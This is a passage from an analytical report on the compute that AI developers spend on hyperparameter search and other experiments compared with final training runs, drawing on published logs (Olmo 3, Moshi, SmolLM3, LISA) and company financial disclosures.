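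The researchers kept that model out of the fit and trained it with 120 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest, while those from four earlier formulas were 0.4% to 1% above it. Small differences in loss can matter. In the GPT-3 experiment, a model with 2.5% lower loss had results like those of a model twice its size. The Step Law also came within 0.25% of the lowest loss on three other data mixtures and within 0.5% on mixture-of-experts models.

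Still, the test model was only at the top of the fitted range. Olmo 3 32B has about 30 times as many parameters as the test model and trained on 55 times as many tokens. As models and datasets grow, small errors in the exponents cause larger errors in the predicted settings. If the true exponent on N were −0.5, the formula's learning rate would be too low by a factor of about two after a 30-fold increase in parameters.

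Published rules differ on whether to raise or lower the learning rate as training data increases. For ten times as many tokens, the Step Law roughly doubles the learning rate and makes the batches 3.7 times as large. For the same increases in data and batch size, the Apple rules would lower the learning rate by about 40%. An earlier Microsoft formula also lowers it as data increases. The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the difference. In the Step Law experiments, the best learning rate was higher when training ended at a fixed low rate instead of a tenth of the peak.

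Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested the Step Law on models with 250,000 to 2 million parameters, far below the range used to fit it, in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* Across 815 runs, the best settings still followed power laws, and the best batch size didn't depend on model size. But the learning rates predicted by the Step Law were too high by a median factor of four.

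Developers need to extrapolate from small models to large ones, so a more useful test is to apply the formula fitted to the tiny models at a larger scale. At 1.07 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, it gives a learning rate of about 0.0011, a third below the Step Law's, and a batch size of 6.3 million tokens, nearly six times too large. The tiny models also trained on simple children's stories with a much smaller vocabulary, so Romanyukov and colleagues can't attribute the difference to size alone.

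### When a one-off study pays back

Deriving the Step Law took about 3,700 training runs, nearly 1 million GPU-hours on H800 chips and roughly 100 trillion tokens. These totals are plausible together, but they imply that the chips were used inefficiently. Even if every model had 1 billion parameters, training at six operations per parameter per token would take only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 17% of what the chips could do at peak speed in that time.

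The study used about as much chip time as pretraining Olmo 3 32B. For a developer that would otherwise run 59 trials at a thousandth of each final run, the study pays back after this many models:

| Final run | GPU-hours | 59 trials | Models needed to recover 1 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B pretraining | 977,000 | 58,000 | about 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 164,000 | about 6 |
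| Grok 4 | 246 million | 14.5 million | 1 |

With trials at a hundredth of the final run, even the Olmo team would recover the cost of the study after two models. For a run like Grok 4's, the study would cost 0.4% as much as the run, so a small improvement in the settings would justify it.

Developers that use the published formula don't have to pay for the original study, but they do have to check that the formula holds for their own data, schedule and architecture. A frontier developer would also be applying it to models far larger than any in the study. A sensible check would be to run a few trials at intermediate sizes, but these can cost more than the cheap search. Six trials at a hundredth of the final run's cost are as expensive as 60 at a thousandth.

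### Where transfer fails

Some of the clearest failures to transfer settings come from post-training. In the preference-tuning study, Mahadik and colleagues copied settings between Qwen3 models without rescaling them. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters ranked the nine shared settings similarly, and so did the three models with 4 to 14 billion. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, so settings that worked well on the small models tended to work badly on the large ones.

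The best of the nine settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model. Stopping runs of the 4-billion-parameter model after 30% of training would have identified its best setting. A complete run of the smaller model takes about 43% as much compute as one of the larger model, so in this case the proxy used more compute per trial than stopping early and still led to the wrong setting, which a better search method wouldn't have prevented.

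Very small models can also be hard to measure. At 0.6 billion parameters, two language models used as judges gave conflicting rankings of the settings, but they largely agreed at the larger sizes.

Settings didn't carry over between data sets either. The best setting for one set of preference data was the worst of the nine for another at 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may have affected some rankings. Yang and colleagues were similarly cautious about post-training and chose their fine-tuning settings by hand after training the full-size model.

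It is less clear how well data mixtures transfer. Yen and colleagues cite evidence that good mixtures transfer better than good learning rates, but in their own simulator the best mixture changed with model size. They also tried to predict the loss of models with 1 billion parameters. Using only other runs of that size, they explained 66–86% of the variation. Adding runs with 700 million parameters raised this to 92–99%, and adding all the smaller runs as well did not improve it further. If a useful proxy has to be 70% as large as the target, it saves only about half the compute per trial, even if its training data shrinks in proportion.

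The rules can also fail on new architectures. For example, many recent models normalise the vectors used in attention, which shares parameters across parts of the model that the original rules treat as separate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to derive new rules for that component. Problems that depend on scale or numerical precision may not appear in a proxy, as when the tuned GPT-3 model diverged in 16-bit arithmetic.

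Developers still need experiments closer to full size for these choices. Ten tests that each use a tenth of the final run's compute use as much in total as the final run itself, or about 17 times as much as a 59-trial search with each trial at a thousandth. This fits the pattern in Moshi's logs, where a small share of the runs used most of the compute.

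## Experiment logs that developers have opened

Outsiders need a record of the runs behind a model, or at least of the GPU-hours used, to find out what experiments cost in practice. Few developers publish one. The most detailed accounts come from groups committed to open research, whose models are far smaller than frontier models.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI used 8.34 million GPU-hours to build the Olmo 3 models, not counting synthetic data generation, and 82.2% of them went to experiments. Morrison and colleagues break the total down by stage. Mid-training is the continued training on better data after pretraining, and here it includes the extension to long documents:

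| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Experiments | Experiments' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 67,000 | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% |
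| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% |

The final runs produced the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, each in a version that follows instructions and a version that reasons at length. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final runs cost about $3.0 million and the experiments cost $13.7 million.

Experiments took 97.1% of the compute for preference tuning, but the runs are so short that these experiments made up only 1% of all experiment compute. Experiments took the smallest share of compute in pretraining, which still used more experiment compute than any other stage. Pretraining and mid-training together account for 76% of all experiment compute, so a better way of choosing experiments would save the most there.

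Morrison and colleagues don't separate hyperparameter search from other experiments. They attribute the high share in mid-training to tests of data recipes and mixtures. However, they do report one small search, in which the Olmo team tried four learning rates when fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model and merged the results of two. Those two are in the list of final runs, at about 9,000 GPU-hours each. The two discarded runs presumably used about the same amount, which together would be about 0.3% of experiment compute.

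The power measurements help check whether experiments use chips less fully than final runs do. Experiments took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy, so a GPU-hour of experiments used about 8% less energy than a GPU-hour of final runs. The difference is small, but power is only a rough guide to FLOP. In reinforcement learning, for example, the chips that update the model sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for other chips to generate text.

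Counting synthetic data generation could change the final-run share a lot. The team used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips to generate the data, but those hours aren't comparable with the H100 hours in the table. Carbon emissions allow a rough comparison. Final runs caused 19% of the estimated emissions from computing if data generation is left out, 16% if it counts as an experiment, and 32% if it counts as part of the final runs.

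### How fast the experiment share has grown

The institute also published *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), which covers its earlier models, with between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters. According to the abstract, development had about 50% of the environmental impact of training. In 2026, Morrison and colleagues restated this as about 50% of total compute. These claims differ because if development is half of training, it is only a third of the total.

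According to the 2025 tables, development used 459 MWh and training used 913 MWh, so development took 33% of the total. López-Rauhut and colleagues also read the study this way. Development's share of the institute's energy use therefore rose from 33% for the older models to 81% for Olmo 3, a bigger jump than the 2026 paper describes. For every MWh used in final training, the institute used 0.5 MWh on experiments for the older models and 4.2 MWh for Olmo 3.

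The older figure is less exact for two reasons. Development used 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%, though that total may leave out one model that the institute trained on a different supercomputer. The training figure also includes six models that the institute never released, and counting them as experiments raises development's share of energy from 33% to 40%.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of training stages. A pretraining-only project has one major development cycle, while Olmo 3 had at least six. This can't be the whole explanation, because even within pretraining, experiments took 68.5% of the compute. The team also seems to have run many more experiments for each pretraining run.

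The 2025 study also counts runs, which the Olmo 3 account doesn't. The institute made 813 development runs, and about 70% of their impact came from models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The 156 runs in the 13-billion-parameter group used 116 MWh, compared with 230 MWh for the final run. All the experiments in that group, including any hyperparameter search, therefore used about half as much energy as the final run, and the average experiment used about a 300th as much. The 13-billion-parameter model probably also benefited from what the team had learnt on smaller models.

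### Moshi's 3,534 runs

Kyutai used 3.26 million GPU-hours over nine months to build Moshi, and final runs took less than 4% of those hours. The true share is lower, because López-Rauhut and colleagues had no detailed data on extra machines Kyutai rented for three months. They also left out data acquisition and processing, so the total probably excludes generating synthetic speech, although it includes training the model that generates it.

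The final-run share depends heavily on how new each part of the system was:

| Part of Moshi | Final run's share of its compute |
|---|---|
| Audio tokenizer | 0.9% |
| Main speech model, pretraining | 3.9% |
| Main speech model, post-training | 0.9% |
| Main speech model, fine-tuning | 2.0% |
| Speech generator, post-training | 10.6% |
| Speech generator, fine-tuning | 8.2% |
| Underlying language model | 15.5% |

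The speech generator is a variant of the main model, so Kyutai had already done much of the design work. The language model is a standard design, and its share is close to Olmo 3's 18%. López-Rauhut and colleagues think Moshi's overall share is so low partly because speech-to-speech models were new. Kyutai had to run more of its tests at large scale because it lacked the years of published results that language model developers use to plan small experiments.

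López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute 71% of the compute to "architecture design and hyperparameter tuning". This category is much broader than search, because it covers all the core development work, including designs that Kyutai later dropped. Early experiments with alternative architectures alone used about 25% of the project's compute. If most of these fall within the 71%, less than half of the project's compute is left for the rest of the category, and much of that is still model design. A little search falls outside the category, because runs with badly chosen hyperparameters can be counted as failed runs. Search probably used far less than 71% of the compute, but the published categories don't show how much less.

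The language model might give a better idea of how much compute hyperparameter search uses, since López-Rauhut and colleagues believe that developing the standard parts involved only such a search. Kyutai used about 5.5 times as much compute to develop the model as it did on the final run. That seems like a lot for search alone, since 59 trials at a thousandth of full size would use only 6% of the compute of a full run. Either Kyutai ran its trials at a much larger scale or the development figure includes other work. Outsiders can't check which, because Kyutai supplied only totals for this model.

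In the logs of the other parts, about 42% of the runs used less than one GPU-day each. Even at a full GPU-day each, these runs would have totaled about four GPU-years, or just over 1% of the compute in the logs. Nineteen runs used more than three GPU-years each and together accounted for 30% of the compute.

The average ablation used roughly 20 times as much compute as the average failed run. Kyutai ran most of the ablations after it had trained the final model, to test its design choices for publication. Better hyperparameter search wouldn't have made these ablations unnecessary.

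Validation and evaluation during training used 10% of the compute in the logs, about two and a half times as much as the final runs. About a quarter of the evaluation compute was used to generate samples for people to judge. A developer who wants to stop bad trials early needs some of these checks.

### SmolLM3 and BLOOM

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, published a simpler account of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives the number of chips and days for each part of the work:

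| Work | Chips | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Pretraining ablations | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Mid-training ablations | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 |
| Total | | | 437,760 |

The arithmetic is right. Ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, which is 58% as much as the main run and 37% of the total. The accompanying text gives 20 days for the pretraining ablations instead of 15, but using 20 days on the same number of chips only raises the share of the total from 37% to 40%. The account leaves out post-training and lists no synthetic data generation.

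More than a quarter of the compute used outside the final training run went to a restart and debugging rather than to choosing settings. The team restarted training after 1 trillion tokens because they found an unexpected problem at scale. The restart and debugging took as many GPU-hours as all the mid-training ablations.

Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations. Its standard test of a design choice trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes a day and a half on eight GPUs. That is about 290 GPU-hours, or roughly a thousandth of the main run. A hundred such tests would account for only a quarter of the ablation compute, so larger tests must have used most of it. The team also tested the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which should take around 2,500 GPU-hours each time.

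Little of this was systematic hyperparameter search. Hugging Face advises developers to start from the architecture and hyperparameters of a proven model, change one thing at a time and avoid exhaustive grid searches. SmolLM3 built on the recipe for its predecessor, SmolLM2. Some of the search behind SmolLM3's settings therefore took place in earlier projects, including other developers', and is not included in the account of SmolLM3.

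For BLOOM, an older case, López-Rauhut and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Luccioni and colleagues, which found that the final model took 31% of the compute used on the cluster where BigScience trained it. The total excludes work on other machines, so the final model's share of the whole project's compute must have been lower. The 31% is below the 37% that Cottier and colleagues used in their cost estimate, perhaps because the cluster total includes evaluation and other work besides training.

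### An architecture search that seemed 88 times too expensive

People can badly overestimate the cost of a search if they know how long it ran but not how small its trials were. The best-known case is the Evolved Transformer, a model design that Google researchers found by neural architecture search, in which a program proposes designs and trains them to see how well they work.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that this search would emit 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent on GPUs, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The search had run for 979 million training steps. A complete run of the large version of the ordinary Transformer takes 300,000 steps and 84 hours on eight GPUs, so they calculated:

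979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours ≈ 274,000 hours

This estimate treats the search as about 3,260 complete runs of the large model, but the Google team had searched with a small proxy task and scaled up only the best designs. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, found that the estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Dividing 3,260 by 18.7 gives about 175 complete runs. For Google, whose data centres are more efficient, the estimate was 88 times too high, and the search actually emitted 3.2 tonnes.

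In the same table, Strubell and colleagues gave a much more accurate estimate for the search, 32,623 hours on one of Google's own chips. This almost exactly matches the 200 chips and 6.8 days that Patterson and colleagues report. Strubell and colleagues didn't calculate emissions from this estimate because Google hadn't published the chip's power use. The error seems to have come from the conversion to GPUs, where they treated every step as a step of the full-size model.

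The mistake was understandable. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the use of proxies was hard to spot in the original paper, and they recommend that researchers measure and publish their own energy use so that others don't have to estimate it. Someone could make the same mistake with SmolLM3 by assuming that 100 ablations each took as many GPU-hours as the main run. That would give a total of 27.6 million GPU-hours, 240 times as many as Hugging Face used for ablations.

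Press reports also wrongly counted the search's emissions as part of training one model. Google ran the search once, and others could reuse the result. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer in a single later model, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced. Assigning the whole search to the first model overstates the resources that model needed and understates those behind every later model that uses the result.

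### A log of hyperparameter searches

Strubell and colleagues had complete logs for one of their own models, LISA, which analyses the grammar and meaning of sentences. LISA took 172 days to develop. In that time the team ran 123 small grid searches, which produced 4,789 jobs and used about 240,000 GPU-hours. Training the model once takes 120 GPU-hours, so the project used as much compute as about 2,000 full training runs, or about 16 for each grid search.

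This is the only account here that counts hyperparameter searches as such. It also comes from a time when trials were large compared with the final run:

| Project | Average experiment, as a share of the final run |
|---|---|
| LISA | 42% |
| OLMo, 13 billion parameters | 0.3% |
| SmolLM3, ablations only | at most 0.4% |

The projects differ too much for a precise comparison, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. LISA needed so little compute that the team could train it thousands of times, while the developers of the other two had to keep each experiment small.

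LISA's developers could have saved a great deal of compute with a better search method. Strubell and colleagues noted that software for random and Bayesian search already existed but language researchers rarely used it. In theory, successive halving can test 81 settings with the compute of 5 full training runs, while the average grid search for LISA used the compute of 16 full runs on about 39 jobs. The actual saving is unknown because the figures don't show how well early results would have predicted final ones.

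Patterson and colleagues mention a less compute-intensive example of automated search from around 2021, in which exploration took about as much compute as the final training run, or one full-run equivalent. This is a single project, and they give no breakdown.

### Comparing the accounts

Each account draws the boundary around experiments differently:

| Project | What the account covers | GPU-hours | Runs counted | Experiments' share | Synthetic data generation |
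|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | All training over 172 days | 240,000 | 4,789 | over 99.9% | None mentioned |
| BLOOM | Only the cluster used for the final run | Not given here | Not given here | 69% | Not stated |
| OLMo models up to 13 billion parameters | Development and training, with some unreleased models counted as final | 1.65 million | 813, experiments only | 33% by energy | Not stated |
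| Moshi | Whole project except some rented machines | 3.26 million | 3,534, without the language model | over 96% | Probably excluded |
| SmolLM3 | Pretraining, with mid-training ablations | 438,000 | Over 100 ablations | 37% | None listed |
| Olmo 3 | All training stages | 8.34 million | Not published | 82% | Excluded |

Differences in what the accounts cover explain only part of the spread in the experiments' share. If Olmo 3's account covered just pretraining and mid-training, as SmolLM3's does, the share would be 79%, still about twice SmolLM3's. Hugging Face had a tested recipe, and its project lasted roughly three months. The Olmo team was developing a longer pipeline for two sizes of model, and it may also have had more compute for experiments.

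A forecaster who knows only the compute of a final run therefore can't estimate research compute with much confidence. Leaving out LISA, the totals range from 1.5 times the final runs for the older OLMo models to more than 25 times for Moshi. Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4 times contains the older OLMo models, SmolLM3 and the recorded part of BLOOM, but not Olmo 3 or Moshi. Olmo 3 is the newer language-model project with the fullest account, and its position above the range suggests that forecasters should raise the range for current models, though one project is thin evidence for how far.

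### What a log shows about search methods

Logs can give an upper limit on the compute a better search method could have saved. SmolLM3's pretraining ablations took 16% of the recorded compute, so a better method could have saved no more than that at this stage, even if every ablation had been a hyperparameter trial and the method had made them all unnecessary. The same reasoning gives a limit of 33% for Olmo 3's pretraining experiments, but this is too loose to be of much use because many of them tested things other than hyperparameters.

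It is hard to tell from a log whether a developer already searches efficiently. If a run ends after an hour, it may have crashed, a researcher may have cancelled it, or a search algorithm may have stopped it because other settings looked better. Kyutai's logs for Moshi contain many short runs because it cancelled most failed runs quickly, and they show no sign of an automated method. Successive halving would also produce many short runs.

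Comparing projects over time doesn't solve the problem. The Allen Institute for AI is the only developer here with two accounts, and the share that went to experiments more than doubled between them. Its search methods may have improved in that time, but it also added training stages, trained larger models and ran more experiments for each of them. Those changes would hide any saving from better search.

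To measure a saving, researchers would need to know each run's purpose, its planned length and why it ended. They would also need to estimate how much compute the same team would have used with its old method, for example by repeating a few searches both ways on small models. López-Rauhut and colleagues have put data from Kyutai's logs online, so others could try to sort Moshi's runs by purpose in more detail, but they would still have to ask Kyutai's researchers which runs were hyperparameter trials.

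## What company accounts show about spending on experiments

Commercial developers keep their experiment logs private, but publicly traded companies must publish their accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents include their spending on compute for research. Denain and Wu used these figures, along with press reports about OpenAI, to estimate the share of compute spending that went to final training runs.

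### From spending to a share

Developers pay for a model's compute months before they release it. Denain and Wu therefore took a year of spending and matched it to the models that the company released in the year beginning one quarter later. They estimated what the final runs of those models cost, mostly by converting FLOP to dollars, and divided the total by the spending:

| Company | Spending period | Models released | Research compute | Final-run share | Implied cost of final runs |
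|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

These shares are rough. For the Chinese companies, the assumed ranges for utilisation and chip prices alone give a 90% interval from about half the estimate to about double it, or 6–25% for Z.ai. Denain and Wu use the same utilisation and price for every model in each simulated draw because they think both depend mostly on market conditions, so an error in either affects all the models and doesn't average out. Still, Z.ai's final runs would have to cost about four times the estimate to reach half of its research compute spending, so the finding that they are a minority looks fairly safe.

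The choice of period also matters when spending grows quickly. Epoch AI separately puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025. If the two figures use the same definition, Z.ai spent only $33 million in the previous six months, and moving the period by three months could change the total a lot.

For MiniMax, the same breakdown gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for the twelve months ending on the same date. Either MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024 or the figures use different definitions. If it spent as much in that quarter as it averaged over the next three quarters, its final-run share would be about 17% instead of 22.6%.

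Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the text and 1–10% in the appendix. Using the lower range moves the midpoint on a logarithmic scale from 10% to about 3%, which makes this stage roughly three times as expensive per FLOP. If reinforcement learning took a tenth of the FLOP in Z.ai's final runs, the change would raise the cost of those runs by about 44%, and a 12.3% share would become nearly 18%. It is unclear from the article which range produced the published shares.

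### How OpenAI's figure is built

OpenAI's spending figure comes from documents it gave investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw, so the figure for the last quarter of that year is a projection. Epoch AI considers the totals approximately right because they fit OpenAI's reported revenue and heavy losses. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If it were three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final training runs would fall to 8%.

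Most of the final-run cost comes from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

That is about four fifths of the $480 million. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the last quarter that Epoch AI counted. If the release had come one quarter later, the same method would have given a final-run share of about 2%, even though OpenAI probably trained the model between May and September 2024. The share for a given year can therefore change a lot depending on when one large model is released.

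The estimate also implies that final runs accounted for 16% of the $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training. Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI separates training from research, but the training budget evidently covered much more than the runs behind released models.

### The video model behind MiniMax's higher share

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of Hailuo 02, a video generator. MiniMax hasn't disclosed enough about the model's training compute for a precise estimate. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and developers tend to spend more on training commercially important models. This is weak evidence, because a model that was cheap to train can still support a popular product.

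Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. Adding Hailuo 02 back raises the share to 16% at the low end of the model's cost range and 48% at the high end.

The 12.2% figure is too low for MiniMax's other models because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments for those runs in total spending. If Hailuo's share of research compute matched its share of revenue, the figure for the other models would be about 18%.

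The published numbers are also inconsistent. Denain and Wu describe $18 million as about 40% of the cost of MiniMax's final runs, but a 22.6% share implies that those runs cost $32 million, of which $18 million is 56%. Medians of uncertain quantities needn't add up exactly, which may explain part of the gap.

### What the rest of the money buys

It would be wrong to read the other 77–90% of spending as the experiments' share of FLOP, because experiments use chips less fully than final runs do. Suppose final runs reach 25% utilisation and everything else averages 15%. The shares in FLOP would then be higher than the shares in dollars:

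| Company | Final-run share of spending | Final-run share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 15% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 19% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 33% |

The 15% is only an illustration, and the power measurements from Olmo 3 hint at a smaller correction.

The remainder also includes unreleased models, basic research and synthetic data generation. If OpenAI had trained one more model as expensive as GPT-4.5 without releasing it, that run would account for 8% of its research compute spending. Denain and Wu also leave out models that a company sold directly to customers without a public release. They expect this omission to matter little, because such models were probably lightly modified versions of the released ones.

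Synthetic data could matter more, because the accounting used here puts the cost of generating it in the remainder even if the final run trains on all of it. If OpenAI had spent a tenth of its $5 billion generating data for released models, counting that as part of their training would raise its final-run share from about 10% to about 20%. The three companies' figures don't list this cost or the cost of hyperparameter search separately.

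Z.ai's figure also leaves out some research compute, because it includes only what the company paid outside providers, and Z.ai owns and leases some equipment as well. Its true research spending was therefore somewhat higher and its final-run share somewhat lower. MiniMax rents all its research compute, and OpenAI rented nearly all of its compute in 2024, so their bills cover almost everything they used.

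### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu use these shares to examine a common claim about catching up. A company at the frontier has to try many ideas that fail, but a follower can learn which ones worked and skip much of the experimentation. If so, final runs should make up a larger share of the follower's research compute.

Followers learn by reading papers, hiring staff from leading companies and studying how rival models behave. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, perhaps a tenth as much as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

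A follower can also train on a leading model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. Researchers have transferred much of R1's ability to smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on another model's output can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold.

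Epoch AI doubts that all this makes up for having a tenth of the compute. Leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models. A follower that knows the recipe still has to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leader moves on. Imitation alone is unlikely to produce a good reasoning model, so the follower probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning.

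MiniMax's 22.6% share fits the catch-up claim, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't clearly fit it. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share looks almost the same as Z.ai's. Even the 22.6% is weak evidence, because the intervals are wide and OpenAI's share depends on when it released GPT-4.5. Also, OpenAI's figure is for 2024, while most of the Chinese spending was in 2025, after developers had begun to put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

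Data from more companies would help, but the final-run share would still be a poor test of the claim, because imitation can shrink the final run as well as the experiments. If a follower spends half as much on both, its share stays the same. The followers clearly spent less in absolute terms. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on everything other than final runs, compared with $190 million at Z.ai and $110 million at MiniMax. To find out how much of that difference comes from copying, a researcher would have to compare what companies spent to reach the same level of capability.

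### Anthropic's prospectus and other disclosures

The first public figure for Anthropic's research compute came from *The Information*, which reported in December 2025 that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year. Epoch AI treats this as research compute. From the reported revenue and profit margin, Epoch AI estimates that serving customers cost another $2.7 billion.

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, published in October 2026, allows a partial check of Epoch AI's estimates. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $7.3 billion for all compute in 2025, so Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion was 7% too low. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total expenses, $9.7 billion, was further off. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion on nearly $4.6 billion of revenue, which implies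 expenses of over $12 billion.

The prospectus doesn't state research compute as a separate item. Anthropic treats all its compute as one shared pool and gives no account of how it divides that pool between research and customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the research part by subtraction:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
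|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

By this estimate, Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year and is now at least 66% of its total compute spending, up from about half. However, the category includes Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, so spending on research compute could be lower than $5.93 billion.

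Spending has since risen faster than the amount of compute it buys. According to Sacra, a provider of data on private companies, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. About $5 billion of the quarter's compute was short-term capacity at higher prices. Converting the whole bill to FLOP at the usual $2 per GPU-hour would probably overestimate how much compute Anthropic used.

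Listing documents also show that developers now rent compute to each other. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX says it is training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while selling Anthropic capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II for $1.25 billion a month. Forecasters who estimate a developer's compute from the size of its data centres therefore have to subtract the capacity it rents out.

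OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) puts total costs at $34 billion and reports that nearly half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Payments to a cloud supplier can cover both research and serving users, so these figures aren't enough to update the $5 billion estimate for 2024. A prospectus might contain the detail needed, but OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027, according to *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (Hürriyet Daily News).

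For Anthropic, the cost of the final runs is now the harder number to find. Costa's audit found no public compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026, so nobody can repeat Denain and Wu's division with the new accounts. If final runs' share of Anthropic's compute spending were between OpenAI's 9.6% and MiniMax's 22.6%, Anthropic would have spent roughly $0.6–1.3 billion on them in the first half of 2026. That range assumes that Anthropic divides its compute as companies that spent far less did in earlier years.

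## Whether search savings appear in published data

A developer with a better search method can use less compute on experiments, find better settings with the same compute, or use the compute it saves for more training. These choices should change different figures:

| What the developer does | Research compute | Training compute | Performance for a given training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the saving | falls | unchanged | unchanged |
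| Finds better settings | unchanged | unchanged | rises |
| Runs more experiments | unchanged | unchanged | may rise |
| Enlarges the final run | unchanged | rises | unchanged |

### How large the saving could be

If the developer keeps the saving, research compute falls by this fraction:

saving = e × h × (1 − 1/s)

Here, e is experiments' share of research compute, h is hyperparameter search's share of experiment compute, and s is the speed-up from the new method.

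For Olmo 3, e is 0.82 without synthetic data generation. A reasonable value for s is 2.7, roughly the speed-up that Yen and colleagues measured over simpler methods on their simulator. The value of h has to be a guess, because none of the developers' accounts of recent models separates searches from other experiments. With h at 0.2:

0.82 × 0.2 × (1 − 1/2.7) ≈ 0.10

A 10% saving is small compared with the growth of the field. If research compute grows 4.5× a year, the developer is back to its old total in 26 days. The final-run share rises only from 18% to 20%. Other values of h give:

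| h | Saving | Equivalent growth at 4.5× a year | New final-run share | Saving if search needed no compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 6 days | 18.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 13 days | 19.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 26 days | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| 0.5 | 25.8% | 2.4 months | 24.3% | 41% |
| 1 | 51.6% | 5.8 months | 37.2% | 82% |

The last row is the upper limit, where every experiment is a hyperparameter trial (h = 1). Its final-run share of 37% would be clearly higher than the 10–23% that Denain and Wu estimate for three companies. But h can't be close to 1 for a developer that also tests data mixtures and architectures. Based on Moshi's logs, search appears to have taken less than half of its experiment compute. Even if h were one half, the new final-run share would be barely above MiniMax's 22.6%.

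Faster search methods make little difference to this. With h at 0.2, a tenfold speed-up saves 15% of research compute. Each further speed-up saves less, because search is already a smaller share of the total. A second 2.7-fold speed-up would save only about 4% of the remaining research compute.

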